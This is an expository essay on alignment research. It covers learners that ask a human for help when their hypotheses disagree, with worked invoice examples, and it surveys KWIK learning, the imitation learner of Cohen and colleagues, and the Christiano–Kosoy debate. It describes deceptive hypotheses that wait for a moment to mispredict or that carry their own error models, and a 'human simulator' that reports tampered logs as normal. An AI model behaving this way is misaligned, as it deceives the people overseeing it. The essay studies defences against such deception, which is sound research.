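# When a learner asks a human for help and the human may be wrong

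## How a learner that asks when its hypotheses disagree is meant to work

Some designs for safe machine learning train a program to act or answer as a particular human would, and have it defer to that human whenever it is unsure. The program keeps many hypotheses about how the human behaves. If all the hypotheses that still look plausible make the same prediction, the program acts on it without asking. If they disagree, it asks the human, follows the answer, and gives less weight to the hypotheses that predicted something else.

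The design is meant to guard against deceptive hypotheses, which predict a human well until a wrong prediction would serve some other end. A search through a huge space of programs for a good predictor could turn up such a hypothesis, and its past accuracy would not reveal the deception. Alignment researchers discuss this problem under the name "inner alignment". Cohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, argued that a learner can avoid the damage by asking for help when plausible models disagree. The learner never has to work out which hypothesis is deceptive, as long as it has one good hypothesis among its hypotheses and stops whenever any plausible one disagrees. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, explains that a deceptive hypothesis can then only agree with the good one or block the output.

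### Three hypotheses and four invoices

Suppose a program handles invoices for an office manager, who pays some and refuses others. It has three hypotheses about how she decides. The order rule, which is the true hypothesis, says that she pays whenever the invoice matches an order on file. The size rule says that she pays any invoice under €1,000. The third hypothesis agrees with the order rule on every invoice except one, a demand for €90,000 from an unfamiliar account with no order behind it, which it predicts she will pay.

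Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, which is how much the learner believes it before counting any of her answers. Here the weights are 0.2 for the order rule, 0.5 for the size rule and 0.3 for the deceptive copy. The true hypothesis must be on the list with a weight above zero, an assumption that learning theorists call realizability, but it need not have the largest weight.

| Invoice | Order rule | Size rule | Deceptive copy | What happens |
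|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200, order on file | pay | pay | pay | program pays |
| €3,000, order on file | pay | refuse | pay | program asks; she pays |
| €400, no order | refuse | ruled out | refuse | program refuses |
| €90,000, no order, unfamiliar account | refuse | ruled out | pay | program asks; she refuses |

The €3,000 invoice is a disputed question, meaning that two hypotheses predict different answers to it. Her answer contradicts the size rule, whose weight drops to zero. Rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 gives posterior weights of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the order rule and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the deceptive copy. So when the €90,000 demand arrives, the deceptive copy has more weight than the order rule, which is the true hypothesis. A program that followed its heaviest hypothesis, or took a weighted vote, would pay. A program that asks when its hypotheses disagree would not, so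 it loses nothing by giving the wrong hypothesis more weight.

### Learning with permission to say "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, gave this kind of learner its general form and called it KWIK learning, after the title. An adversary picks a target function from a class the learner knows, then supplies inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know". Every prediction must fall within a fixed tolerance of the truth. A single miss makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay within a small limit set in advance. When the learner says "I don't know", it sees the output, which is exactly right in the noise-free case. The number of times it says this must stay under a bound.

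KWIK learning forbids errors and allows hostile inputs, while two older frameworks each offer only half of this. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner studies a batch of correctly labelled examples and must then be accurate on new ones drawn from the same distribution. The mistake-bound framework allows arbitrarily hostile inputs, but it also allows errors and counts them. Against a deceptive hypothesis a learner needs both protections, because one error at the right moment is enough for such a hypothesis to succeed, and that moment will not look like a random draw from the past. The original reason was simpler, namely that a learner that acts changes what it will see next.

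When the class is finite and the answers are noise-free, an almost trivial method works. Li and colleagues call it the enumeration algorithm:

1. Keep a list of all hypotheses that no answer has yet contradicted.
2. For each new input, collect the predictions of everything on the list.
3. If there is only one prediction, give it.
4. If there are several, say "I don't know", look at the true output, and strike out every hypothesis that predicted something else.

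Each query removes at least one hypothesis, because at least two disagreed and they cannot both be right. No query removes the true hypothesis, so a learner with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 times. The invoice program, which had three hypotheses, reached this limit with two queries. If the list becomes empty, the target was not in the class.

In their example, a bar has n regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who either man is. Memorizing the outcome for every possible crowd could take 2ⁿ queries, but there are only n(n − 1) ways to choose the two men. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs, so enumeration needs at most 89 queries, while memorizing might need 1,024.

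Banning errors can still greatly increase the number of queries. One example is a rule whose answer is "yes" only when certain of n yes/no conditions all hold. A learner that may guess can learn it with at most n + 1 mistakes by guessing "no" when in doubt. A KWIK learner may need roughly 2^(n/2) queries. For n = 40, that is about a million queries, compared with at most 41 mistakes. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) cites a result that allowing a small number of mistakes reduces the number of abstentions for certain infinite classes. That trade-off looks poor here because the tolerated mistake could be the €90,000 one.

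The scheme can predict a human's answers if its predictors are changed to give probabilities, as a sensible model of a person would. Suppose the learner has a hundred expert predictors, at least one of which is good, meaning that it predicts about as well as the learner's computing resources allow. For each yes/no question, every expert gives the probability that the human will say yes. If all the experts with a decent record so far agree to within a small tolerance, the learner outputs one of their probabilities. Otherwise, it asks the human, then rewards or penalizes each expert according to the answer. The questions come from the task at hand, so the human avoids the artificial borderline cases that a learner tends to produce when it composes its own questions. The scheme is hard to scale, because KWIK guarantees are easy to get for a hundred experts or for linear predictors but hard to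 get for much richer classes.

### An imitator for humans who do not always do the same thing

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, dealt with a much richer class of hypotheses. Their learner imitates a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets, so mistakes can't be undone. Each hypothesis is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far. The list of hypotheses can be countably infinite and could include every program that computes such a policy. Since the human may act partly at random, no single action refutes a hypothesis outright, so the learner can no longer work by striking hypotheses off the list. Instead, it goes through four steps at each moment.

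It first computes posterior weights, using only the actions that the human chose. For a policy π with prior weight w(π),

$$w(\pi \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; w(\pi) \prod_{k \,:\, \text{human chose } a_k} \pi(a_k \mid \text{history before } k).$$

The product leaves out the learner's own actions because they carry no information about the human. If they were included, the learner would be learning from its own behavior.

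Next, the learner forms the plausible set. It ranks the policies by posterior weight and keeps a policy if its weight is at least α (the threshold) times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With α = 0.01 and posterior weights of 0.7, 0.295 and 0.005, the learner keeps the first two policies and drops the third. The set has at most 1/α members.

Then, for each action, it takes the lowest probability that any policy in the plausible set gives to that action, and performs the action with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than one. Whatever is left over is the probability of a query:

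$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} \pi(a \mid \text{history}).$$

In a query the human picks the action, and the human's choice is what happens.

Suppose the probability that the manager pays some invoice is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 under three plausible policies. The lowest probability of paying is 0.6 and the lowest probability of refusing is 0.1, so the program pays with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If the probability of paying were 0.8 under all three policies, the program would never ask. It would pay four times in five and refuse once in five, as she would. The program asks only when its hypotheses disagree about the probabilities, however uncertain the human's choice is.

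Taking the minimum protects against deception. As long as the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, the learner cannot take any action on its own with a higher probability than the human would. An action the human would never take gets probability zero, whatever the other hypotheses predict. A deceptive hypothesis can only lower an action's probability, which makes the learner ask for help more often.

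All of this depends on the true hypothesis staying in the set. Write w for its prior weight. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues puts the probability that it stays in the plausible set at every step, for ever, at no less than 1 − α/w. A designer should therefore set α well below w, and they suggest a few orders of magnitude. Their Theorem 1 limits the asking. With |A| the number of available actions,

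$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^{\,3}\right] \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The cube weakens this guarantee. A query probability that shrank like 1/√t would satisfy the theorem, because its cubes have a finite sum, but the learner would keep asking forever, though less and less often. The theorem also gives no time after which the human is no longer needed. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether it can be improved. They suggest reducing its effect by having the learner always query at first, after which the posterior weight of the truth can serve as a new and much larger prior weight.

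In a toy experiment, the human works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes/no features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, and for each client and feature she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown numbers with three possible values each, or 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses. A client quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than a hundred times better than the human's own. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, over twenty runs of 32,768 steps, the learner made an average of 487 ± 53 queries per run, and no client ever quit. A client needs a recommendation on only three steps in eight, so the human handled about 4% of the real decisions. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible hypotheses gave a certain recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the learner made it unaided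 with the minimum probability, 0.11.

If all the hypotheses in the toy example start out equal, w is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. Theorem 2 then gives an excellent guarantee, a chance of at most about five in a billion that the truth ever drops out. Theorem 1 gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ on a sum that could not exceed 32,768 even if the learner asked at every step, so it does not explain the low query count observed in this example at that time scale. The example is also easy for the learner because the human is on the list by construction and none of the half-million hypotheses is deceptive.

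Cohen and colleagues themselves say that the realizability assumption is infeasible in many real settings, as is the need to guess w in order to set α. Cohen had been less concerned about realizability in his forum post, because the imitator can be bigger than the human it models. Demski disagrees. He argues that the learner needs not only room for an exact model of a person but also enough candidates that one of them is exact, and even his deliberately low estimate of the number of possible brains was a googol, 10¹⁰⁰. If the best hypothesis is only close, a rival can outlast it by luck, and then no remaining hypothesis disagrees at the critical moment, so the learner doesn't ask for help.

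Later work keeps the cautious minimum but changes other parts of the method. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) starts from k generative models and draws a candidate output from their average. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the mean over all k, and abstains after R rejections. With s = 1 and R = 1, the chance of any particular output is exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is the imitator's rule, except that the system abstains instead of querying. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same caution to forecasts of harm. They look for a plausible theory that predicts a high risk of harm, and use its estimate as an upper bound on the true risk. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via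 Asking for Help* (2025), the learner asks its mentor not only when its hypotheses disagree but also when the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a situation close enough to the present one.

### How many queries deceptive hypotheses can force

The heavy dependence on 1/w could be a flaw in the proof or unavoidable given the problem. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, addressed this question with an example in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. On one decision, not known in advance, all N − 1 bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the other decisions, a different bad hypothesis predicts that the correct action would be a catastrophe, while all the other hypotheses predict correctly.

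On every decision, the learner sees one hypothesis disagree with all the others. The majority is right on N − 1 of these decisions, but on the remaining one the lone hypothesis is the true one and siding with the majority is fatal. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask. Each answer on an ordinary decision removes only one false hypothesis, while the answer on the fatal decision removes all the false ones that are left. If the fatal decision is equally likely to come at any point, the learner makes about N/2 queries on average and N − 1 at worst. With equal prior weights, w is 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w.

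Ordinary Bayesian prediction does far better, because its total error grows only like the logarithm of 1/w. The difference matters at realistic values of w. Christiano guessed that the prior weight of a correct model of a human is below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Even at that bound, the base-2 logarithm of 1/w is 10¹⁴, which is a large but imaginable number of queries, while 1/w is far too many to ask.

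Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, replied with an algorithm that confines the linear growth in the number of questions to the deceptive hypotheses. It handles yes/no decisions and deterministic hypotheses. It takes a lower bound, δ, on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and an upper bound, ε, on the total prior weight of all deceptive hypotheses. Before it begins, the learner discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. On each round it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict yes and of those that predict no. If one side leads by more than ε, or if all surviving hypotheses agree, the learner outputs the answer with more weight. Otherwise it asks the human and discards the hypotheses that the answer contradicts.

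This rule does not require the hypotheses to be unanimous. Honest but mistaken hypotheses can be outvoted, so the learner makes fewer queries, but the guarantee is weaker. The rule guarantees only that the output is one the harmless hypotheses would have produced by themselves, since deceptive hypotheses cannot create a lead of more than ε. Kosoy explicitly makes two separate assumptions, that such an output is good enough and that asking never turns a safe course into an unsafe one.

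The count of queries comes in two parts. The learner asks only when the two sides are within ε of each other. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε this means a nearly even split, so any answer wipes out about half of it, and roughly log(1/ε) queries bring the total down to the neighbourhood of ε. After that the halving may stop, but every query still removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, and only about ε/δ of those can fit into what remains. The total is about

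$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion, the first part comes to about 20 queries and the second to 1,000. The formula also fits Christiano's example, where almost all the prior weight is deceptive. There ε is close to 1 and δ is 1/N, so the ratio is about N.

Christiano agreed that this settled the count for deterministic humans, and expected something like (ε/δ)² for humans who act partly at random. They still disagreed about the size of ε/δ. Under the usual kind of prior, every extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight. If the intended model takes 100 bits more to write down than an effective deceptive one, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ and the scheme is unworkable, and 100 bits is a tiny difference in models of a trillion bits. Christiano gave a ratio that bad a significant probability. Cohen was inclined to disagree,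 because a deceptive hypothesis has to compute the right answer and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that computes the right answer ought to be shorter by itself. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Neither had a proof, and Demski, writing a few months later, regards the lack of any such bound on complexity as the heart of the inner alignment problem.

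Cohen also argued that the number of queries grows only logarithmically early in learning. Most wrong hypotheses are then wrong about nearly everything, so a single observation, such as one paragraph of text, would rule out at least half of the weight on hypotheses ranked above the truth. Growth becomes linear only when the surviving hypotheses can all predict correctly and go wrong at separate, chosen moments, and by then the truth may hold a respectable share of the weight. This seems right as far as it goes, but the low estimate of the number of queries then depends on an assumption about which hypotheses survive. Christiano wanted that step formalized because the estimate now depends mostly on it.

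### Where the human enters the proofs

The KWIK learner, the imitator and Kosoy's algorithm all model the human as a source of answers with convenient properties. Their guarantees depend on those properties at different points.

- The human answers correctly. This enters when the learner updates its weights. Enumeration and Kosoy's algorithm strike out every hypothesis that contradicts the answer, and the true one survives only because the answer is right. Had the office manager, in a hurry, paid the €90,000, the program would have deleted the order rule and been left with the deceptive copy alone. For the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, whose human acts partly at random, a correct answer is a draw from the true hypothesis, and Theorems 1 and 2 both treat every queried action as one.
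- The human answers promptly. This is built into the order of events. In the protocol of Li and colleagues the output arrives before the next input does. For the imitator the human's choice is the action for that step, so the step cannot end without it. None of the schemes has any notation for a query that is still open.
- Asking does not change the answer. The KWIK adversary may choose the questions, but the target function is settled before the first of them, and Kosoy's deterministic hypotheses are just as fixed. The imitator allows more. Its human may react to the whole history, including how often the learner has asked before, and Theorems 1 and 2 still hold provided that some hypothesis on the list describes a human who reacts in that way. Only the further theorems, which compare whole courses of events with and without the imitator, require fairness, meaning that neither the human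 nor the environment behaves differently according to who chose the earlier actions.

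## Deciding what counts as a wrong answer

The designer has to decide what the true hypothesis describes before anyone can call an answer wrong. If the invoice program is meant to do what this office manager would do, the true hypothesis describes her, including her mistakes. If it is meant to pay what the company owes, the true hypothesis is a rule about invoices, and her answers are evidence about that rule, some of it misleading.

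### The same manager under both designs

Suppose the company owes the money on an invoice if and only if the invoice matches an order on file. The manager tries to follow this order rule but makes random mistakes on 5% of invoices.

A designer who wants the learner to imitate the human doesn't need to define error. The true hypothesis is the human's policy, which pays a matching invoice with probability 0.95 and an unmatched one with probability 0.05. The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues already allows policies like this, so Theorems 1 and 2 hold unchanged. But the learner copies the human's mistakes. At first it pays unmatched invoices less often than the human does, because it uses the lowest probability that any plausible policy assigns. Once the plausible policies agree on 0.05, it pays about one unmatched invoice in twenty without asking anyone, even if the invoice is fraudulent.

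A designer who wants the right answer gives each hypothesis two parts: a rule for what the company owes, and an error model, which gives the probability of each answer she might give, depending on which answer the rule makes right. Here every hypothesis uses the same error model, in which she answers correctly with probability 0.95. The starting weights from the earlier example are 0.2 for the order rule, 0.5 for the size rule and 0.3 for the deceptive copy. She then pays the €3,000 invoice, which has an order on file. That answer has probability 0.95 under the order rule and the deceptive copy, and 0.05 under the size rule. Multiplying each starting weight by its probability gives 0.19, 0.025 and 0.285, which rescale to posterior weights of 0.38 for the order rule, 0.05 for the size rule and 0.57 for the deceptive copy. The size rule keeps some weight because she might have slipped, but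 a second answer of the same kind would take it below 0.3%.

An imitator that started with the same three rules and the same slip rate would arrive at these weights. The designs differ only in how the learner then acts. A learner that seeks the right answer should ignore the error model when it acts, because acting on its prediction of her answer would make it an imitator. If every plausible rule makes "refuse" the right answer, it refuses every time, rather than 95% of the time, and pays none of the hundred fraudulent demands.

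Only the error model lets the learner do better than the human. Christiano makes this point about learning human goals in general in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a learner imitate that person. To do better, the learner also needs to know which parts of the person's behavior not to copy, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". He thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

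### Why her answers cannot show where she is wrong

The example worked because the manager's mistakes were rare and had nothing to do with which invoice she was looking at. *Label Noise* (2024), which reviews work on learning from wrongly labelled data, describes some conditions under which a learner can ignore the noise entirely. If the error rate depends on the right answer (say she wrongly refuses more often than she wrongly pays), the learner can correct for the errors, but only if it knows the error rates or can estimate them under further assumptions. In the most general setting, the error rate also depends on the question.

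People sometimes make persistent errors, where the same person gives the same wrong answer whenever a question comes up. Suppose some suppliers send the same invoice twice. The company owes nothing on the duplicate, but the manager sees a matching order and pays it every time. Now consider three hypotheses that start with equal weights and disagree only about duplicates. The learner has asked the manager about ten duplicates, and she has paid them all.

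| Hypothesis | Right answer on a duplicate | Predicted chance that she pays | Relative weight after ten payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | refuse | 0.05 | 1 |
| Duplicates are owed | pay | 0.95 | 6 × 10¹² |
| Blind spot | refuse | 0.95 | 6 × 10¹² |

Each payment multiplies the weight of "duplicates are owed" relative to "random slips" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so ten payments multiply it by 19¹⁰, or about six trillion. "Random slips" contains the correct rule for every invoice but the wrong model of her errors. Because the learner can only check hypotheses against her answers, it ends up giving more weight to a false rule that predicts her mistakes than to a true rule that doesn't.

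Adding the "blind spot" hypothesis gives the learner a correct explanation to consider, but the learner can't distinguish it from "duplicates are owed" because both predict the same answers. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at its prior value. If both are in the plausible set, the learner asks about every duplicate for as long as it runs, and no answer removes either hypothesis. The limit of N − 1 queries for N hypotheses no longer holds, because it assumed that each query would remove at least one.

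A deceptive hypothesis can also benefit from having its own error model. It may include the claims that the company owes the €90,000 and that the manager will refuse by mistake. It then predicts her refusal perfectly and loses no weight when she refuses. While the order rule stays plausible, the program still asks because the hypotheses disagree, but her answer no longer counts against the hypothesis that favors the payment. To make answers count against deceptive hypotheses, a designer has to restrict the error models, for instance by giving every hypothesis the same one.

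### Predicting what people would say

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano considers the problem in a different setting, a neural network trained on human answers to questions about the world. He contrasts two policies that such training might produce. The "intended policy" answers honestly to the best of the system's knowledge. The "instrumental policy" does whatever scores well in training, for example by predicting how a human would answer. The two policies give the same answers to questions that people can answer reliably, but they differ when people are mistaken or deceived. In one of his examples, an intruder enters a datacenter and alters the surveillance logs. A person who checks the logs would report that nobody came in, and a system that predicts human answers would report the same.

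Christiano gives two reasons to expect training to produce the human-predictor. First, the training answers may contain predictable errors, which a system that predicts people would fit better than an honest one. Second, a system that already models people can reuse that model to predict their answers, while honest answering needs extra machinery to translate its world model into language. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* illustrates the second reason with a world model of a trillion bits. Honest answering adds 10,000 bits to it, and predicting humans adds 1,000. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, the human-predictor would start with 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the honest answerer. Error-free training answers would leave that ratio unchanged, and answers with predictable errors would increase it. Christiano notes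 that even a small advantage in fit eventually dominates in a large enough dataset.

The Alignment Research Center later used the names "human simulator" and "direct translator" for the same pair. In an example from its *ELK prize results*, a camera shows a diamond on a pedestal. If the picture is false, the human simulator still reports that the diamond is there, while the direct translator reports that it is gone.

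### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of the identification problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The observed behavior is π = p(R). Their Theorem 1 is that for every behavior π and every reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is short, because a planner that produces π for every reward meets this condition. More observation can't help, since they already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Using an earlier result on corrupted rewards, they add that whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the behavior makes the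 loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual remedy for a result like this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program and found that this preference doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as short as any that fit. The person might want nothing and act mechanically, or might want only to do exactly what they do and succeed perfectly. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it. The program for the reversed version is only a few bits longer.

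When each invoice gets a yes or no, "the order rule is right and she errs 5% of the time" predicts the same answers as "the opposite of the order rule is right and she errs 95% of the time". A designer excludes the reversed explanation by assuming that she is right more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, and it cannot be learned from observation.

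Their further claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that human bias is intricate. Irrelevant numbers, for example, sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This shows that the sensible explanation is long, but not that a shorter explanation of the same behavior exists. The reversed explanation is a problem either way. None of this affects an imitator, which has to predict π but never has to split it into parts. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to find out what they want.

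*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who sees only a user's choices cannot always tell whether the user is biased. In its model, the user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, so an option that succeeds with probability μ looks to that user like one that succeeds with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). With u = 1, v = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, this is 0.7. The user's picks then have exactly the same distribution as those of an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time, however long the observer watches. No test based on the picks can therefore have an error rate below one half for both kinds of user.

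### Assumptions and outside checks

The replies to these results all rely on something besides the human's answers. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. But a person could consistently plan against their own goals, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In simulated navigation tasks, learning the bias could beat assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network.

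It also helps if the person's errors shrink over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still learning and whose average loss per step shrinks to zero. A predictor that names the person's latest choice as the best one loses, in total, at most one unit more than the person does. That identifies the best action in the long run, but not how good the other actions are, and they prove that no method can guarantee learning the latter for every such person. The result doesn't cover the manager who pays every duplicate, because her losses continue at the same rate.

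Another approach is to assume a limit on how many human answers are wrong without assuming which ones. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* applies this to debate, in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim before a judge. The post supposes that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of questions, and lets the opposing debater overwrite that fraction of the human answers. A claim then wins only if some argument for it survives the overwriting. A commenter asked how anyone could check ε where there is no ground truth. One reply was to collect better answers for comparison, using larger teams, more expertise and more time. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it, which bases ε on what is competitive rather than on how often people are wrong.

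Christiano's own proposal also uses a better source of answers, a second, more careful labelling process that catches mistakes in the simple one. A system that has only learned to predict the simple process fails on the questions where the two differ. It could still learn to predict the careful process, including any mistakes left in it. Christiano did not expect most of the details to hold up. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with him, reported numerous problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, along with patches for some of them.

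An outside check can also be an experiment. Biechy and colleagues let the observer force an option to fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives the option up, while one with strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test works because the observer caused the failures and so knows they are real. It can miss a bias that doesn't depend on what the user already believes. If a user always recognizes failures but overlooks some successes, a run of forced failures looks the same to that user as to an unbiased one.

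An inaccurate error model can still be useful, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far behavior may depart from several standard models before the inferred goals go wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that correcting human feedback for bias improved learning even when the bias was detected imperfectly, but warns that overriding a preference someone has explicitly expressed risks paternalism. If the manager pays a struggling supplier before the order comes through, an error model might classify the payment as a slip when she meant it as a kindness.

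### What a proof about one design leaves open in the other

An imitator is judged against the human it imitates. Cohen and colleagues show in their Theorem 5 that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the human in charge throughout stays unlikely with the imitator, provided that the true hypothesis remains in the plausible set and the fairness condition holds. This protects against disasters that the manager would almost never cause, but not against her ordinary mistakes. A manager with a 5% slip rate has a 99.4% chance of paying at least one of a hundred fraudulent demands, so the guarantee does not cover the event "the company pays a fraud".

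A learner that looks for the right answer can outperform the human, but the imitator's proofs don't directly apply to it. Theorem 2 keeps the truth in the plausible set only if the rule and its error model together describe how she actually answers, so the realizability assumption must also cover her mistakes. Theorem 1 limits how long plausible hypotheses can disagree about what she will answer, but not how long they can disagree about what is right, so the duplicates can generate queries forever.

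The two kinds of guarantee are easy to confuse because "true hypothesis" and "accurate prediction" can describe either. If the manager supplies the outputs in KWIK learning, her treatment of duplicates satisfies every condition, since her answers follow a fixed rule without noise. The learner becomes perfectly accurate by the theorem's measure and pays every duplicate. According to Biechy and colleagues, alignment methods typically make the same substitution when they treat what users do as a reliable proxy for what users want. If a theorem measures errors against the human's own answers, it guarantees that the learner imitates the human, even if the learner was built for another purpose.

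## Tracing what a wrong answer does to the hypothesis weights

Suppose the office manager mistakenly refuses the €3,000 invoice, which has an order on file. The program in the first example deletes every hypothesis that contradicts her answer, so it loses both the order rule and the deceptive copy and keeps only the size rule. From then on it pays every invoice under €1,000, with or without an order, and refuses every larger one. It never asks her again, because it only asks when its hypotheses give different answers, and it has only one left.

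This learner was meant to find the right answers, so the true hypothesis is the correct rule, and any answer that doesn't match it is wrong. The damage from a wrong answer depends on how the learner updates the weights.

### Strict elimination gives no warning

The program asks a yes/no question only when at least one surviving hypothesis predicts yes and at least one predicts no, so at least one hypothesis survives whichever answer she gives. The program therefore never ends up with an empty list, which would show that something had gone wrong.

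Even rare mistakes can eliminate the true hypothesis. The queried error rate, η, is the probability that the human wrongly answers a question the learner actually asks, given everything that came before. If η is the same for every query, the true hypothesis remains after n queries with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. The bar owner with ten regulars might need 89 queries. The probability that the true hypothesis remains after all 89 is 41% if η is 1%, and 1% if η is 5%.

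Kosoy's algorithm, from the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, has the same weakness because it acts without asking whenever all surviving hypotheses agree. A wrong answer could leave only deceptive hypotheses, and the algorithm would then act on any prediction they shared.

### Lowering weights instead of deleting hypotheses

The alternative is to give every hypothesis the same error model, as in the earlier example with a 5% slip rate. The assumed error rate, η̂, is the probability of a wrong answer under this model. The designer sets it in advance to a value below one half.

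With η̂ = 10%, the mistaken refusal of the €3,000 invoice multiplies the weights of the order rule and the deceptive copy by 0.1 and the weight of the size rule by 0.9. The starting weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 after rescaling. With a threshold of α = 0.01, all three hypotheses are still plausible, so the program asks about the next invoice of this kind. If she answers that one correctly, the weights return to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

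When the truth and a rival hypothesis disagree on a question, a wrong answer multiplies the truth's odds against the rival by η̂/(1 − η̂), which is 1/99 at η̂ = 1% and 1/9 at η̂ = 10%. A right answer multiplies them by the inverse. The order of the answers doesn't matter, so these odds depend only on how far right answers outnumber wrong ones on the disputed questions.

If the truth and a single rival start with equal weights, the truth drops out of the plausible set once the wrong answers lead by this many:

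| Threshold α | η̂ = 1% | η̂ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 8 | 15 |

The true hypothesis can survive more wrong answers if the threshold is lower or the assumed error rate is higher, but fewer if it starts with less weight than its rival.

Later correct answers can restore the truth's weight, but only if the learner is still asking. With η̂ = 10% and α = 0.01, three wrong answers in a row take the truth's weight from 50% to about 0.14%, and one correct answer would raise it to 1.2%, back above the threshold. But if there are only two hypotheses, the rival is now the only plausible one, so the learner silently stops asking, as it would under strict elimination, and never gets that correct answer. The truth can recover only if some other plausible hypothesis also disputes the rival's predictions. In the invoice example, the deceptive copy happens to do this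 for the order rule, since both predict that she pays a €3,000 invoice with an order on file. As long as the copy is plausible, the program keeps asking about such invoices.

### When the truth stays plausible

A safety proof therefore has to show that the true hypothesis's weight never drops below the threshold, even briefly. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues shows this for a human whose answers are all drawn from the true hypothesis. The same argument works for a fallible human under one condition on η̂, derived below for yes/no answers.

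Take one rival and look at its odds against the truth, meaning the rival's posterior weight divided by the truth's. On a disputed question, the human answers correctly with probability 1 − η, which multiplies the rival's odds by η̂/(1 − η̂). She answers wrongly with probability η, which multiplies them by (1 − η̂)/η̂. The expected factor is therefore

$$F = (1-\eta)\,\frac{\hat\eta}{1-\hat\eta} \;+\; \eta\,\frac{1-\hat\eta}{\hat\eta}.$$

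If η = η̂, F is 1, because the first term is η̂ and the second is 1 − η̂. F rises linearly with η, because η̂ is below one half and a wrong answer therefore helps the rival more than a right answer does. So F is at most 1 whenever η is at most η̂. If the rival and the truth predict the same answer, the odds don't change.

No rival's odds rise in expectation, so the sum of all the rivals' odds doesn't either. Adding 1 to this sum gives the reciprocal of the truth's weight, so the reciprocal also doesn't rise in expectation. Probability theorists call such a quantity a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value.

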